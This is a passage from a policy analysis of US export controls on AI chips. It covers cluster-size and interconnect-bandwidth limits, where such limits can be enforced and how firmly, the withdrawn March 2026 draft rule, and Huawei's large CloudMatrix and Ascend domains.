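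But a maximum number of partners per chip does not by itself limit the size of a cluster. In a ring exchange, each chip communicates with only two neighbors, so chips limited to 255 partners each could still form a ring of any length. To limit the cluster's size, the chips would all have to be restricted to the same fixed group, for example by accepting only keys that the regulator has issued for that group. Network cards and switches make this harder because they have information only about the devices directly connected to them.

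Cluster-management software covers the whole system, and it may be the easiest place to put a limit if the owner cooperates. Nvidia's commands for splitting a rack into partitions already do something similar. But an uncooperative owner could alter the software, and large clusters mix equipment from suppliers that use different management tools.

A regulator could also put the limit in the cables and network switches around the chips, rather than in the chips themselves, and have inspectors check it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes this for a treaty under which governments verify that none of them is conducting a large training run. Operators would connect existing chips into pods of about 128. Special equipment at the edge of each pod would have a physical switch to choose between normal speed and about 1 megabit per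 second. Inspectors and security cameras would confirm the setting without needing access to any code, data or models.

That limit is 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s), one eight-thousandth of the limit in BIS's example. Scher and Thiergart derived it from the Llama 405B run, in which each pod of 128 chips would have to send about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s. They then assumed that a government trying to cheat could exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, reducing the bandwidth each pod needs to 13 megabytes per second (MB/s). To make the run take 100 times as long even with these reductions, they divided by another hundred and got roughly 125 KB/s.

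They also tested the figure against pipeline parallelism, using a narrower model that a cheating government might design for the purpose. Only 12.5 tokens per second would get through. Even with a hundredfold improvement, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

The limit still had to leave enough bandwidth for answering users' requests. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a busy pod needs to receive 85 KB/s of text, which just fits within the limit. Loading the 810 GB of Llama 405B under the limit would take 75 days, so operators would switch to full speed at set times, perhaps once every 48 hours.

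Faster chips and software have since used up that narrow margin. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, assume up to 10,000 tokens per second per chip for the DeepSeek-R1 model and two bytes per token. A pod of 128 chips would then need about 2.6 MB/s, twenty times the limit from 2024. Scher and Thiergart think text can likely be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would bring the traffic back to about the limit. Without such compression, a regulator would have to raise the limit and accept that it slows training less.

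Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured network traffic during training and use on real hardware, with two servers of two A100s each. Training an 8-billion-parameter model sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while answering text requests sent about 10 KB/s. Image generation came closest to training, with bursts of about 700 KB/s, but stayed below the 1 MB/s limit they suggest. They acknowledge that four chips are far from a commercial data center, but the gap is so wide that it would probably remain even if these measurements were considerably off. A limit of 1 GB/s instead of 1 MB/s would have slowed this small training run only two- or threefold.

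Inspected pods suit governments that have agreed to admit each other's inspectors. An export control has to work even when the buyer has not agreed to inspections, which is the main argument for building the limit into the product. The equipment around a pod is easy to replace, so Scher and Thiergart expect it could be ready in less than two years, but a government that left the treaty could also remove it easily.

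### What a single group can still do

The 1 GB/s limit hardly affects text inference (running a trained model to answer requests). At 10,000 tokens per second per chip, 256 chips exchange about 5 MB/s with their users, or 0.5% of the limit. Loading the 70-billion-parameter model takes just over two minutes. A buyer with a hundred groups could serve a hundred times as many users, because the copies of the model do not need to communicate.

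BIS's example limits the number of chips in each group but not the number of groups a customer may buy, so the exemption is a larger concession than the word "small" suggests. This does little harm if the main danger lies in training, but it removes control over how much AI a rival can run.

Much of reinforcement learning can also be done under the limit. In this training, a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so one group of chips can do the training while other groups generate attempts. After an update, the training group sends out its new parameters, which takes 140 seconds at 1 GB/s for the 70-billion-parameter model. A server outside the groups can pass on copies. Sending updates every ten minutes would use the link less than a quarter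 of the time, and the other groups would keep working with slightly outdated parameters. The attempts they send back are text, at most a few megabytes per second from each group.

One group still does all the updates, and it can train on at most 240,000 tokens per second. Extra groups are therefore useful mainly when the company discards most attempts and trains only on the best. Sending the parameters once at 125 KB/s would take 13 days, so the company could send them frequently only if inspectors allowed many more periods at full speed.

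Even the stricter limit does not stop a developer from using many groups of chips to write training text for another model. A trillion tokens take up about 2 terabytes, which a 1 GB/s link carries in 35 minutes. Scher and Thiergart warn that if most of the computation in training shifts to producing such text, limits on networking would not restrict most of it.

Developers can also customize a finished model with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For 200 million additional parameters, the gradients total 0.4 GB, and sixteen groups can exchange them in under a second at 1 GB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list LoRA and reinforcement learning among the methods that might get past a limit, but leave a full analysis to later work.

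A buyer can also train inside one group, where the limit has no effect. In 90 days, 256 H100s at 40 percent of their peak perform about 8 × 10²³ operations, enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.9 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B needed nearly 50 times as many operations and would take one group about twelve years. DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best openly available models at the end of 2024, is a more troubling comparison. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which a group of 256 could supply in about fifteen months.

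Computing power would limit the group more than memory would. The 256 chips have about 20 terabytes of memory. If 80 percent of that is usable and training takes 16 bytes per parameter, they can hold a model of roughly a trillion parameters during training. But if the model used all its parameters for every token, the group could train it on only about 130 billion tokens in 90 days, less than a hundredth of Llama's training data.

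A company with sixteen groups could also run sixteen separate experiments at once. Developers use a significant share of their chips to try out ideas rather than to do final training runs, and much of that work needs no more than 256 chips.

### Why a limit counted in chips loosens

A group's capacity is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's capacity. If a rule limits only the number of chips, the group's capacity grows with each new chip generation. The table assumes 256 chips running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit performance, with 80 percent of their memory usable.

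| Chip | Operations in 90 days | Parameters that fit during training |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.0 trillion |
| H100 | 7.9 × 10²³ | 1.0 trillion |
| B200 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 trillion |

A group of B200s has about seven times the capacity of an equal number of A100s, but the legal limit on group size is the same for both. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, 256 B200s could train DeepSeek-V3 in six or seven months instead of fifteen.

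Vendors can also change what counts as one chip. Nvidia builds the B200 from two large pieces of silicon in a single package and sells it as one processor. A limit of 256 chips would give vendors a reason to put more silicon into each package, much as the 2022 rule gave Nvidia a reason to slow its links.

BIS could avoid both problems by limiting the group's combined total processing performance (TPP). A limit of about 4.05 million, the combined TPP of 256 H100s, would allow 812 A100s but only 112 B200s, and splitting or combining packages would make no difference. BIS has experience with such a measure from 4A003, the older entry for computers. Even this limit would become less restrictive over time as developers found ways to train equally good models with fewer operations.

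The limit on outside traffic does not loosen in the same way. In the 70-billion-parameter example, faster chips would shorten the one second of computing, but the exchange would still take 260 seconds. For inference, the limit becomes tighter, because a faster group produces more text per second. BIS's figure allows about 200 times the traffic estimated above, so this would take many years to matter. But a regulator using the much lower limit for inspected pods would have to revise it regularly.

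### The replies to BIS, and what followed

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, opposed the idea in what it called a "cautionary note." It argued that the cost would go well beyond designing the mechanism, because foreign customers would avoid US chips if they thought the US government could use them for surveillance. It also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could track semiconductors this way, since the industry ships more than a trillion a year.

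The point about tracking does not apply to BIS's example, because the chips in a fixed set check only each other and do not have to report anything. AI chips are also a tiny fraction of the trillion. The concern about customers is stronger. A foreign buyer cannot easily verify what a sealed circuit does, and may not believe that a chip designed to enforce US policy does nothing else. The association did not estimate how many sales would be lost, although BIS had asked specifically about demand.

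The most supportive reply came from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Its *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Request for Comments* focused mainly on question 2 and recommended a pilot program, which the institute argued could improve the export controls and reduce threats to US security.

Other organizations concentrated on different questions. The Software & Information Industry Association (2024) answered four of the seven, but not question 2. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote about question 1, on customers who rent computing power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focused on enforcement and the definition of a data-center chip, and proposed a chip registry and random inspections (CNAS, 2024).

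BIS has not adopted the exemption. Its first follow-up, in April 2024, made corrections and clarifications (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). In January 2025, BIS issued a much broader rule that was explicitly concerned with "large clusters" of advanced chips. The rule extended chip license requirements to more countries and added controls on the parameters of some advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. BIS did not take up the idea of an exemption in its 2026 policy for China either.

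Weak demand may be part of the explanation. An exemption is valuable to a vendor only if the vendor cannot sell a comparable chip without the restriction. Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China with no limit on networking, and since January 2026 it has been able to apply for licenses to sell the H200 there, also with no limit on networking. Neither Nvidia nor its customers had much reason to pay for a less capable product.

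Later proposals try to strengthen the incentive. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) urged the Commerce Department to define security features that would protect chips from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 proposal, would tighten the rules for chips without such features. The proposal built on an exception in the January 2025 rule that let buyers in many countries import up to about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a license. In countries where smuggling was a concern, it would have lowered that limit for ordinary chips but kept it for products with a "High Security" certification. A vendor could earn the certification partly by selling its chips in fixed sets.

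## How firmly a limit on domain size can be enforced

To earn such a certification, or the exemption that BIS described in 2023, a vendor would have to decide how to impose the limit. It could build the limit into the chip's circuits, the chip's firmware, the software that manages the cluster or a network switch outside the product, or it could have the buyer promise not to connect more chips. The choice largely determines who can remove the limit later.

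### Five places to put a limit

| Place | Who can change it | Cost to the chipmaker | Would a violation show? | After resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits left out or disabled | Nobody, short of altering the silicon | A separate version to plan and stock | Yes, if someone examines the chip | Limit stays |
| Signed firmware | The maker, or anyone with its signing key | Moderate, plus years of updates | Yes, if the chip reports to an outsider | Limit stays |
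| Drivers and management software | The owner's administrator | Low | Rarely, because the owner keeps the logs | New owner can reinstall without it |
| Outside switch | Whoever runs the switch | Almost none; the operator pays | Yes, to an inspector on site | Chip leaves the limit behind |
| Contract term | Buyer and seller | Legal work and audits | Only if the seller checks | New owner may not be bound |

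A chipmaker can omit a link from the design or disable it permanently at the factory, typically by blowing microscopic fuses. Makers routinely disable parts of chips for commercial reasons. The main server version of the H100 has 132 working processor blocks out of 144 on the silicon, which lets Nvidia sell chips with small defects. No software can restore a permanently disabled link, but that permanence makes the method expensive. The maker has to forecast demand for the restricted version separately, and if that market closes, it is left with chips that few other customers want. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 was a loss of this kind.

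Circuit design is also a poor way to limit how many chips are connected. A missing or slower port limits how fast a chip communicates, but not how many other chips it can reach. Nvidia's recent gaming cards have no NVLink, yet a buyer can still connect thousands of them through ordinary network cards. To enforce a limit of 256 chips, the product needs cryptographic keys and code to identify the chips it is connected to.

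Firmware can enforce a limit on domain size, and the H100 already has some of the necessary parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the chip checks the signature on its firmware at startup, using keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. A buyer therefore cannot simply install their own version without the limit. But Nvidia can, and so can anyone who steals its signing key or finds a flaw in the check. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on a gaming card through a check involving the driver, the firmware and the chip, but within weeks it released a driver that accidentally lifted the restriction.

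Management software is cheaper still, because Nvidia's partitioning commands already exist, but a limit at this level depends entirely on the owner's cooperation.

An owner can bypass a switch at the edge of the group just as easily, but an on-site inspector can see the extra cable.

Contract terms have a poor record when nobody monitors compliance. Nvidia's terms restrict how its gaming chips can be used, but O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought them in large numbers and connected them to train AI. A condition in an export license has more force than a private contract because breaking it violates federal rules. One of those rules, General Prohibition 10, bars anyone who knows of a violation from taking part in further transactions involving the item. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) points out that this applies to service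 providers too, so a buyer who breaks a condition could lose repairs and support, but only if the violation is detected.

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step scale. A networking limit on the chip gets the lowest rating, "speculative," while a limit in the infrastructure around the chips is rated "near-term." Most of the limits that a regulator could use soon would therefore stop applying to a chip when its owner moves or sells it.

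### Limits that a vendor can lift for a fee

Vendors have a commercial reason to build limits into firmware. With Intel On Demand, Intel sells processors with some functions turned off until the customer buys a license for them. A maker of AI chips could do the same with domain size, selling every customer the same hardware and charging more for larger domains. O'Gara and colleagues think chip companies may want such controls anyway, to keep cheaper products out of markets where the companies charge more.

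This would pay for much of the engineering. The vendor would also routinely issue keys that remove the limit, and would earn money each time. The important question for export controls is then whether sending such a key abroad requires a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which added the control on high-bandwidth memory, also covers software keys. A key that lets someone use hardware, or renews the right to use it, needs the same level of authorization as the hardware. A license for the hardware also covers its key. If the government later imposes a license requirement, for example by blacklisting the buyer, any key sent after that needs a license too. The bureau gave the example of keys for software used to design advanced chips.

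A note in the binding text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)* (2024), exempts keys that "unlock dormant functionality in an item" from the paragraph on keys. Under the same note, new or changed features may in some cases affect the item's classification.

Suppose a vendor exports a rack whose 72 chips can communicate only in groups of eight, and a year later sells the owner a key that joins all 72. The larger domain was dormant functionality, so the paragraph on keys does not apply. The key probably would not change the rack's classification either, though one that unlocked faster arithmetic could. Classification under entry 3A090 is based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and joining the chips alters neither.

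A key that lifts a limit on domain size has little effect on export controls at present, because a chip above the thresholds is on the control list whether or not its domain is limited. It would matter a great deal if BIS exempted products with small domains, since a key could then turn an exempt product into one that should have needed a license. BIS could write the exemption to end when the limit is lifted, and require a license for the key. Or it could return to the wording of 2022, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a given link speed. If BIS applied that wording to domain size, a limit that the vendor can lift would not qualify for the exemption. Only permanent changes to the circuits would qualify, and these cannot count the chips in a domain.

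A key that expires would be treated differently. If the product stopped working unless the vendor renewed its license to operate, each renewal would need the same authorization as the hardware, and BIS could cut off a buyer years after the sale.

### The March 2026 draft rule

The US government came closest to adopting a limit on clusters in early 2026, and it chose software as the means of enforcement. On February 26, a government website listed the Commerce Department's draft, "AI Action Plan Implementation," as under review by other agencies. The draft was meant to replace the January 2025 rule that the Trump administration had abandoned. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters on March 5, described a document that based its conditions on how many chips a buyer wanted.

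Under the draft, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. It could qualify for an exemption if the exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, monitored the chips and the recipient agreed to use software that would prevent them from being clustered with other chips. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the US government. Installations of up to 200,000 could also require visits by US export control officials. For 200,000 or more, the foreign country could have to invest in US data centers or give security guarantees.

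Fudan University's account, which draws on several news reports, differs in some details. It counts purchases in Nvidia GB300s or chips with equivalent capacity, says that buyers of more than 1,000 would probably need approval before applying for a license, and describes both the investment and the guarantees as required in the top tier.

The rule would have applied to allies as well as rivals, but not to blacklisted countries such as Russia, which already cannot obtain the chips. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule could help against smuggling to China and make large installations more secure. He also called the license requirements too broad and suspected that the administration wanted them as leverage in negotiations with allies. Fudan University objected that inspections and disclosure on these terms would put data centers on buyer countries'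 own soil under US supervision.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13. The government gave no reason in its posting, Freifeld (2026) reported, but a former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements within the administration. A US official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft." When BIS repealed most of the January 2025 rule in November 2026, it addressed size differently, by basing a license requirement on the total computing power that a data center provides to certain customers. Morrison Foerster does not list a software condition among the main changes.

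The exemption for small buyers would have covered more capability than its chip limit might seem to allow. A GB300 has about two and a half times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so 999 of them could supply the computing for DeepSeek-V3 in under seven weeks, at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved. Eight such lots joined together could repeat Meta's Llama 405B training run in about 55 days. Without a restriction on clustering, a buyer could have assembled a large training cluster from purchases that each looked minor.

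How strict the condition was depends on what "cluster" meant. A GB300 rack already links 72 chips. If the software had to stop chips from linking to any others, nobody could have used the rack as Nvidia sells it. If it only had to stop links beyond the purchased lot, a buyer could still have trained models on up to 999 linked chips, and the condition would mainly have kept buyers from combining lots. The second reading is more practical, but the software would need a list of which chips belong to which purchase. With ordinary management tools, someone would have to supply that list and keep the owner from editing it.

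As reported, the condition relied on management software and a promise, the two kinds of limit that an owner can most easily remove. The monitoring requirement was the more useful part because it required someone other than the buyer to check. But the exporter would depend on data from the buyer's own machines. If they stopped reporting, the exporter would not know whether the cause was a network failure, a resale or a violation.

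This might have been enough for a hospital or university, which has no wish to build a large cluster and which the exemption would have spared a license application. The condition would also have given prosecutors a clear breach to cite. But a front company that intended to resell its chips could have signed the promise, run the software until the sale, and left the next owner to install something else. Because the draft reserved visits by officials for much larger installations, smugglers had good reason to buy in small lots.

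BIS could have made the condition much stronger by requiring that chips sold under the exemption run only with the vendor's signed software. The limit would then have moved from management software into firmware and stayed with a chip after resale. Vendors would also have had to finish work they have barely started.

### What a durable limit would need

Each chip has to keep its key secret from its owner, which even large companies find difficult to ensure. Ansari cites a series of attacks on SGX, a protected area inside Intel's processors, as a warning. Researchers found these attacks without the resources of a government.

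The chip must accept only updates that the maker has signed, and it must refuse old versions with known flaws. If one company's signature is enough, a stolen key or a mistaken release could undo the limit, so a regulator might require a second signature for any change to the limit itself. An owner can still avoid updates by keeping the machines offline. The maker could have the limit tighten after a certain time without an update, but many customers would resist buying hardware that gets worse by itself.

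Physical protection is the least developed part. The H100's security features protect customers of a shared data center from each other and from its operator's software, but they were not designed to withstand an owner with a laboratory. James Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the AI chip and a separate security processor in an enclosure with sensors that erase the keys or permanently disable the chip if someone opens it. They concede that early versions might have to compromise on security and that reaching a high standard could take several years. O'Gara and colleagues add that AI chips produce a lot of heat, so a sealed enclosure must not interfere with cooling.

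Finally, tamper evidence, such as a broken seal or an erased key, is useful only if an inspector or a remote check can find it. Ansari counts physical inspection among the few mechanisms that are ready now, but it takes a lot of staff and shows only what is there on the day of the visit. Access is a further problem for export controls. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whom Fudan University quotes on the January 2026 policy for China, argues that BIS already has difficulty verifying how exported chips are used once they reach a competitor.

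The most cited estimate of the time required comes from a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne and colleagues. As Ansari summarizes it, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure governance features, and it would take another four years until enough chips had them. A program that began in January 2027 would therefore take full effect between mid-2032 and early 2035. Many older chips without the features would still be running, and their number grows each year the work is delayed. Scher and Thiergart estimated under two years for the equipment around inspected pods.

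The extra silicon would be cheap. Petrie has designed a small circuit that checks a signed permission and stops part of the chip if the permission is missing. It takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies spread over an H100 would use 400 million of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors tight, because circuits that resist attack need extra parts to hide their power use and detect interference. Even if the circuits were several times larger, they would take up only a few percent of the chip. Most of the cost would come from design, testing, the enclosure and support over the product's life, along with any sales lost to competitors whose chips have no such limit.

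### Could a state buyer defeat it?

Skeptics doubt that a limit on domain size could be enforced against a government. A state with a specialized laboratory can open a chip, measure signals inside it and rewire its circuits with a focused beam of ions. The state owns the chip, can take as long as it likes, and needs to find only one method of attack that the limit's designers failed to anticipate.

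Ansari accepts that states can do this but replies that such attacks do not scale. Rare experts must work on each chip individually with expensive machines, and some chips will not survive. A large training run takes thousands of chips, and even a capable state would find it implausibly expensive to alter that many one at a time. The altered chips would also carry physical traces. On this view, a limit is firm enough if breaking it costs companies and smugglers more than obeying it, and if a state that breaks it leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors similarly rely on seals that nobody can cut and restore unnoticed.

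This is convincing for attacks that someone has to repeat on every chip. But a firmware flaw can take a lot of work to find and almost none to reuse, and separate keys for each chip do not help if all the chips run the same faulty code. A state could also have a weakness introduced during design, manufacturing or packaging, so that it is present in every unit. Ansari regards this as the more serious threat from governments.

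Limits on networking have a further weakness that other on-chip limits do not. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate. In the earlier example of sixteen groups, each exchange took 260 seconds at 1 GB/s. If five chips in every group could send at the usual 50 GB/s, the exchange would take about one second, and the whole run would go at roughly half its unrestricted speed. A laboratory that can alter a few chips a week would need months to alter those 80 chips, compared with decades to alter all 4,096.

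The argument that thousands of chips are too many to alter applies much less to a limit on domain size than to a limit on each chip's arithmetic, where every chip has to be opened. The remaining obstacle to bridging domains is that the bridges are visible. They need their own cables and switch ports, and anyone allowed into the building can easily recognize a bundle of fiber between two groups that should be isolated.

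The risk of detection deters only some buyers. O'Gara and colleagues, also drawing on Aarne's report, distinguish attackers who want to avoid discovery from those who are indifferent to it. A cloud company in a third country wants to avoid discovery because exposure could end its supply of chips. So does a government that has signed a treaty and wants others to keep to it. A military program in a country that already expects to be cut off is indifferent, and it would not admit inspectors in the first place. A limit on domain size delays such a buyer only by the time needed to break the limit, perhaps some months for the first cluster and less for the next. The exporting government can then only stop sales of newer chips, which is a serious threat only while the buyer cannot get comparable ones elsewhere.

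## Clusters built with uncontrolled network parts, and proposals to control those parts

Buyers in China can also get AI chips from Huawei. Its Ascend chips are individually well behind Nvidia's, but Huawei makes up part of the difference by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, links 384 chips in one high-bandwidth domain, while Nvidia's largest current rack links 72. Huawei designs the links and switches itself, so a limit on domain size built into American products would not affect Huawei's systems.

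### More chips, each of them weaker

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. Each Ascend 910C chip in Huawei's system has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack. The table combines their ratios with published specifications. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

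| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,200 TB/s | 580 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Electric power | 560 kW | 140 kW | 4.1 |
| Power per unit of 16-bit arithmetic | 1.9 kW per petaflop | 0.8 kW per petaflop | 2.5 |

Huawei's lead in arithmetic speed disappears in number formats with fewer bits. Heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives 1,440 petaflops for Nvidia's rack at 4 bits, or half that without skipping zeros. Huawei's 910C has no 4-bit mode, and its 384 chips together reach about 580 petaflops at 8 bits.

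The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Copper cables cannot carry such fast signals across that many racks, so Huawei uses optical links. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per AI chip, most of them for the domain's own network. Cisco's design for 1,024 Nvidia chips needs 3.5 modules per AI chip. The 48 servers hold seven switch chips each and the switch racks hold another 112, so the domain has 448 switch chips for 384 AI chips.

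In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar domain of 256 H100s, but according to Patel and colleagues it dropped the product because the optics and the two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had a stronger reason to accept those drawbacks because it could not get better chips.

### What Huawei measured

In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Huawei, tested the system by running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They used 256 of the 384 chips, 96 to read users' prompts and 160 to generate replies.

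Bandwidth between servers was less than 3 percent lower than bandwidth within a server. In a typical H100 server, a chip's links to other servers are nine times slower than its links to chips in the same server. The difference showed up in expert traffic. When 256 processors returned results from the experts, each Ascend processor (half of a 910C) achieved 103 GB/s and each H800 achieved 40 GB/s. When sending tokens to the experts, they achieved 54 and 39 GB/s. The comparison favors Huawei because the H800s used their scale-out network instead of NVLink, but an H800 owner has to use that network once the experts occupy more than eight chips.

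Each Ascend chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with 2,172 for an H100 in a published test that used different software. When reading prompts, the Ascend processed 5,655 tokens per second and the H100 processed 6,288. The paper's abstract gives 6,688 for the Ascend, but that projection assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly over the experts.

A 910C therefore delivered about 90 percent of an H100's output with 76 percent of the H100's rated 8-bit speed. Zuo and colleagues present this as higher efficiency per unit of arithmetic. But memory bandwidth is usually the main limit when a model generates text, and the 910C has 96 percent of the H100's bandwidth, so it delivers slightly less output per unit of bandwidth.

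Another test by Zuo and colleagues better indicates the network's contribution. Overlapping computation with communication sped up text generation by 6 to 9 percent on CloudMatrix, compared with a reported 35 percent on H100 clusters. They attribute the smaller gain mainly to Huawei's faster network, which left less waiting time for the overlap to eliminate.

None of these tests involved training. The best evidence on training is another Huawei paper, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which reports that about 6,000 Ascend chips sustained 30 percent of their peak speed while training a 718-billion-parameter model. Meta achieved around 40 percent with Llama 3.1 405B, although that model does not use a mixture of experts and is easier to run efficiently.

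### Announced sizes and delivered systems

Huawei's announcements run well ahead of what it has demonstrably delivered. The company calls a domain of this kind a supernode or SuperPoD.

| System | Largest announced domain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C supernode | 384 chips | More than 1,000 deployed, by Huawei's count |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 chips | In commercial use, with no count or sizes given |
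| Atlas 960 | 15,488 chips | Announced in 2025 |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 chips | Announced in September 2026; first chips due in early 2027 |

The count of 910C systems, about 1,000, comes from TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A year earlier the count was just over 300, according to technical notes on Ascend compiled by Lockwood. If every system has its full 384 chips, Huawei has deployed about 384,000 chips in these systems.

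The largest 950-generation configuration with any public detail is much smaller than the maximum. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a system of 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets that Huawei planned to show at an October conference. In November, the first cluster with the 950DT, the version with faster memory, began operating in a Chinese coastal city for customers abroad. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts its cost at about $150 million. Even if all of that went to chips, it would buy only 7,500 at an assumed $20,000 each, so the cluster is probably smaller than one full Atlas 950 domain.

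Huawei announced the 15,488-chip Atlas 960 in its 2025 roadmap, as Verdict reported at the time. The 960E may be a separate model rather than a reduced version of it. The 960E's main new feature is optics mounted beside the chips. Huawei says 5,500 of these optical units replace 40,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. Lockwood gives 48,000 modules, which fits the new units' stated speed better.

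Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100 but more than twice its link bandwidth, at 2 TB/s. Huawei is also encouraging other companies to build on its technology. In its slides, Huawei (2026) promises open access to UnifiedBus, the protocol that connects the chips, and to the SuperPoD design. American companies also have an open standard, UALink, which AMD and others back as an alternative to NVLink. It allows up to 1,024 AI chips in a domain, and Alibaba has a seat on the board of the consortium that writes it. US export rules generally do not cover published specifications, so a Chinese designer can use either protocol without a license.

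### What a larger network cannot supply

To repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in 60 days, with its chips at 40 percent of their peak performance, a Chinese company would need about 61 CloudMatrix systems drawing 34 megawatts. About 100 of Nvidia's racks would do the same work with 14 megawatts. The extra 29 million kilowatt-hours would cost $2.3 million at 8 cents each, while the CloudMatrix hardware would cost about $500 million at the $8.2 million per system that Lockwood lists. Poor energy efficiency is therefore a minor expense for one run, especially in China, which Patel and colleagues argue is short of chips but not power.

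The shortage of chips is much harder to get around, because no arrangement of switches can add to the total computing power of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Because Nvidia's chips are also several times faster, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, which means Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

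Those 880,000 H100 equivalents would still be enough for 47 clusters of the size needed for the Llama run. This estimate overstates training capacity, because half of the chips are a version with slow memory that Huawei designed mainly for reading prompts. Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 950DT chips in 2026, enough for 39 full Atlas 950 domains if Huawei used them for nothing else. Huawei's networks thus let China concentrate scarce chips on a few large projects, but they help much less if it wants to serve hundreds of millions of users and run thousands of experiments as well.

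Memory is the main bottleneck for now. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chip manufacturing is the other difficulty. Each 910C contains two pieces of processor silicon, each about 665 square millimeters, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made many of these pieces. For the 950, which depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, Huawei reduced each piece to about 400 square millimeters. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, because a smaller piece is less likely to contain a defect.

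In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. In October, Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reported that quotes for the 950DT had risen 20 to 50 percent in two months, mainly because of memory costs. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Ascend supply fell far short of domestic demand and that the company had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Huawei has nonetheless begun renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

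Analysts disagree about how good Huawei's networking is. Patel and colleagues consider Huawei's domain "arguably a generation ahead" of Nvidia's. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, write that Nvidia's H200 is generally thought to have the advantage in cluster-wide networking, software and performance per watt. Both could be right, because a large domain does not guarantee that tens of thousands of chips will work together reliably for months. But Tang and Tran give no measurements, and the H200 usually comes in domains of eight chips.

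### Switches, routers and entry 4A003.g

Huawei's success raises the question of whether governments should also control network parts. US chip rules leave most of them out. In 2023 an exporter asked how to classify a router or switch component that meets the thresholds of entry 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it had not intended the chip controls to apply to telecommunications equipment. It "would not classify a router or switch in Category 4," the part of the control list for computers, so these devices stay outside entry 4A090 even if they meet its thresholds. BIS added that the entries for encryption products could cover some of them.

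An older entry, 4A003.g, comes closer to addressing the problem. It covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of several computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 GB/s per link in one direction. That threshold is low by today's standards. The usual network connection for one H100 carries 50 GB/s, and even a 25-gigabit port on an ordinary business server carries about 3 GB/s.

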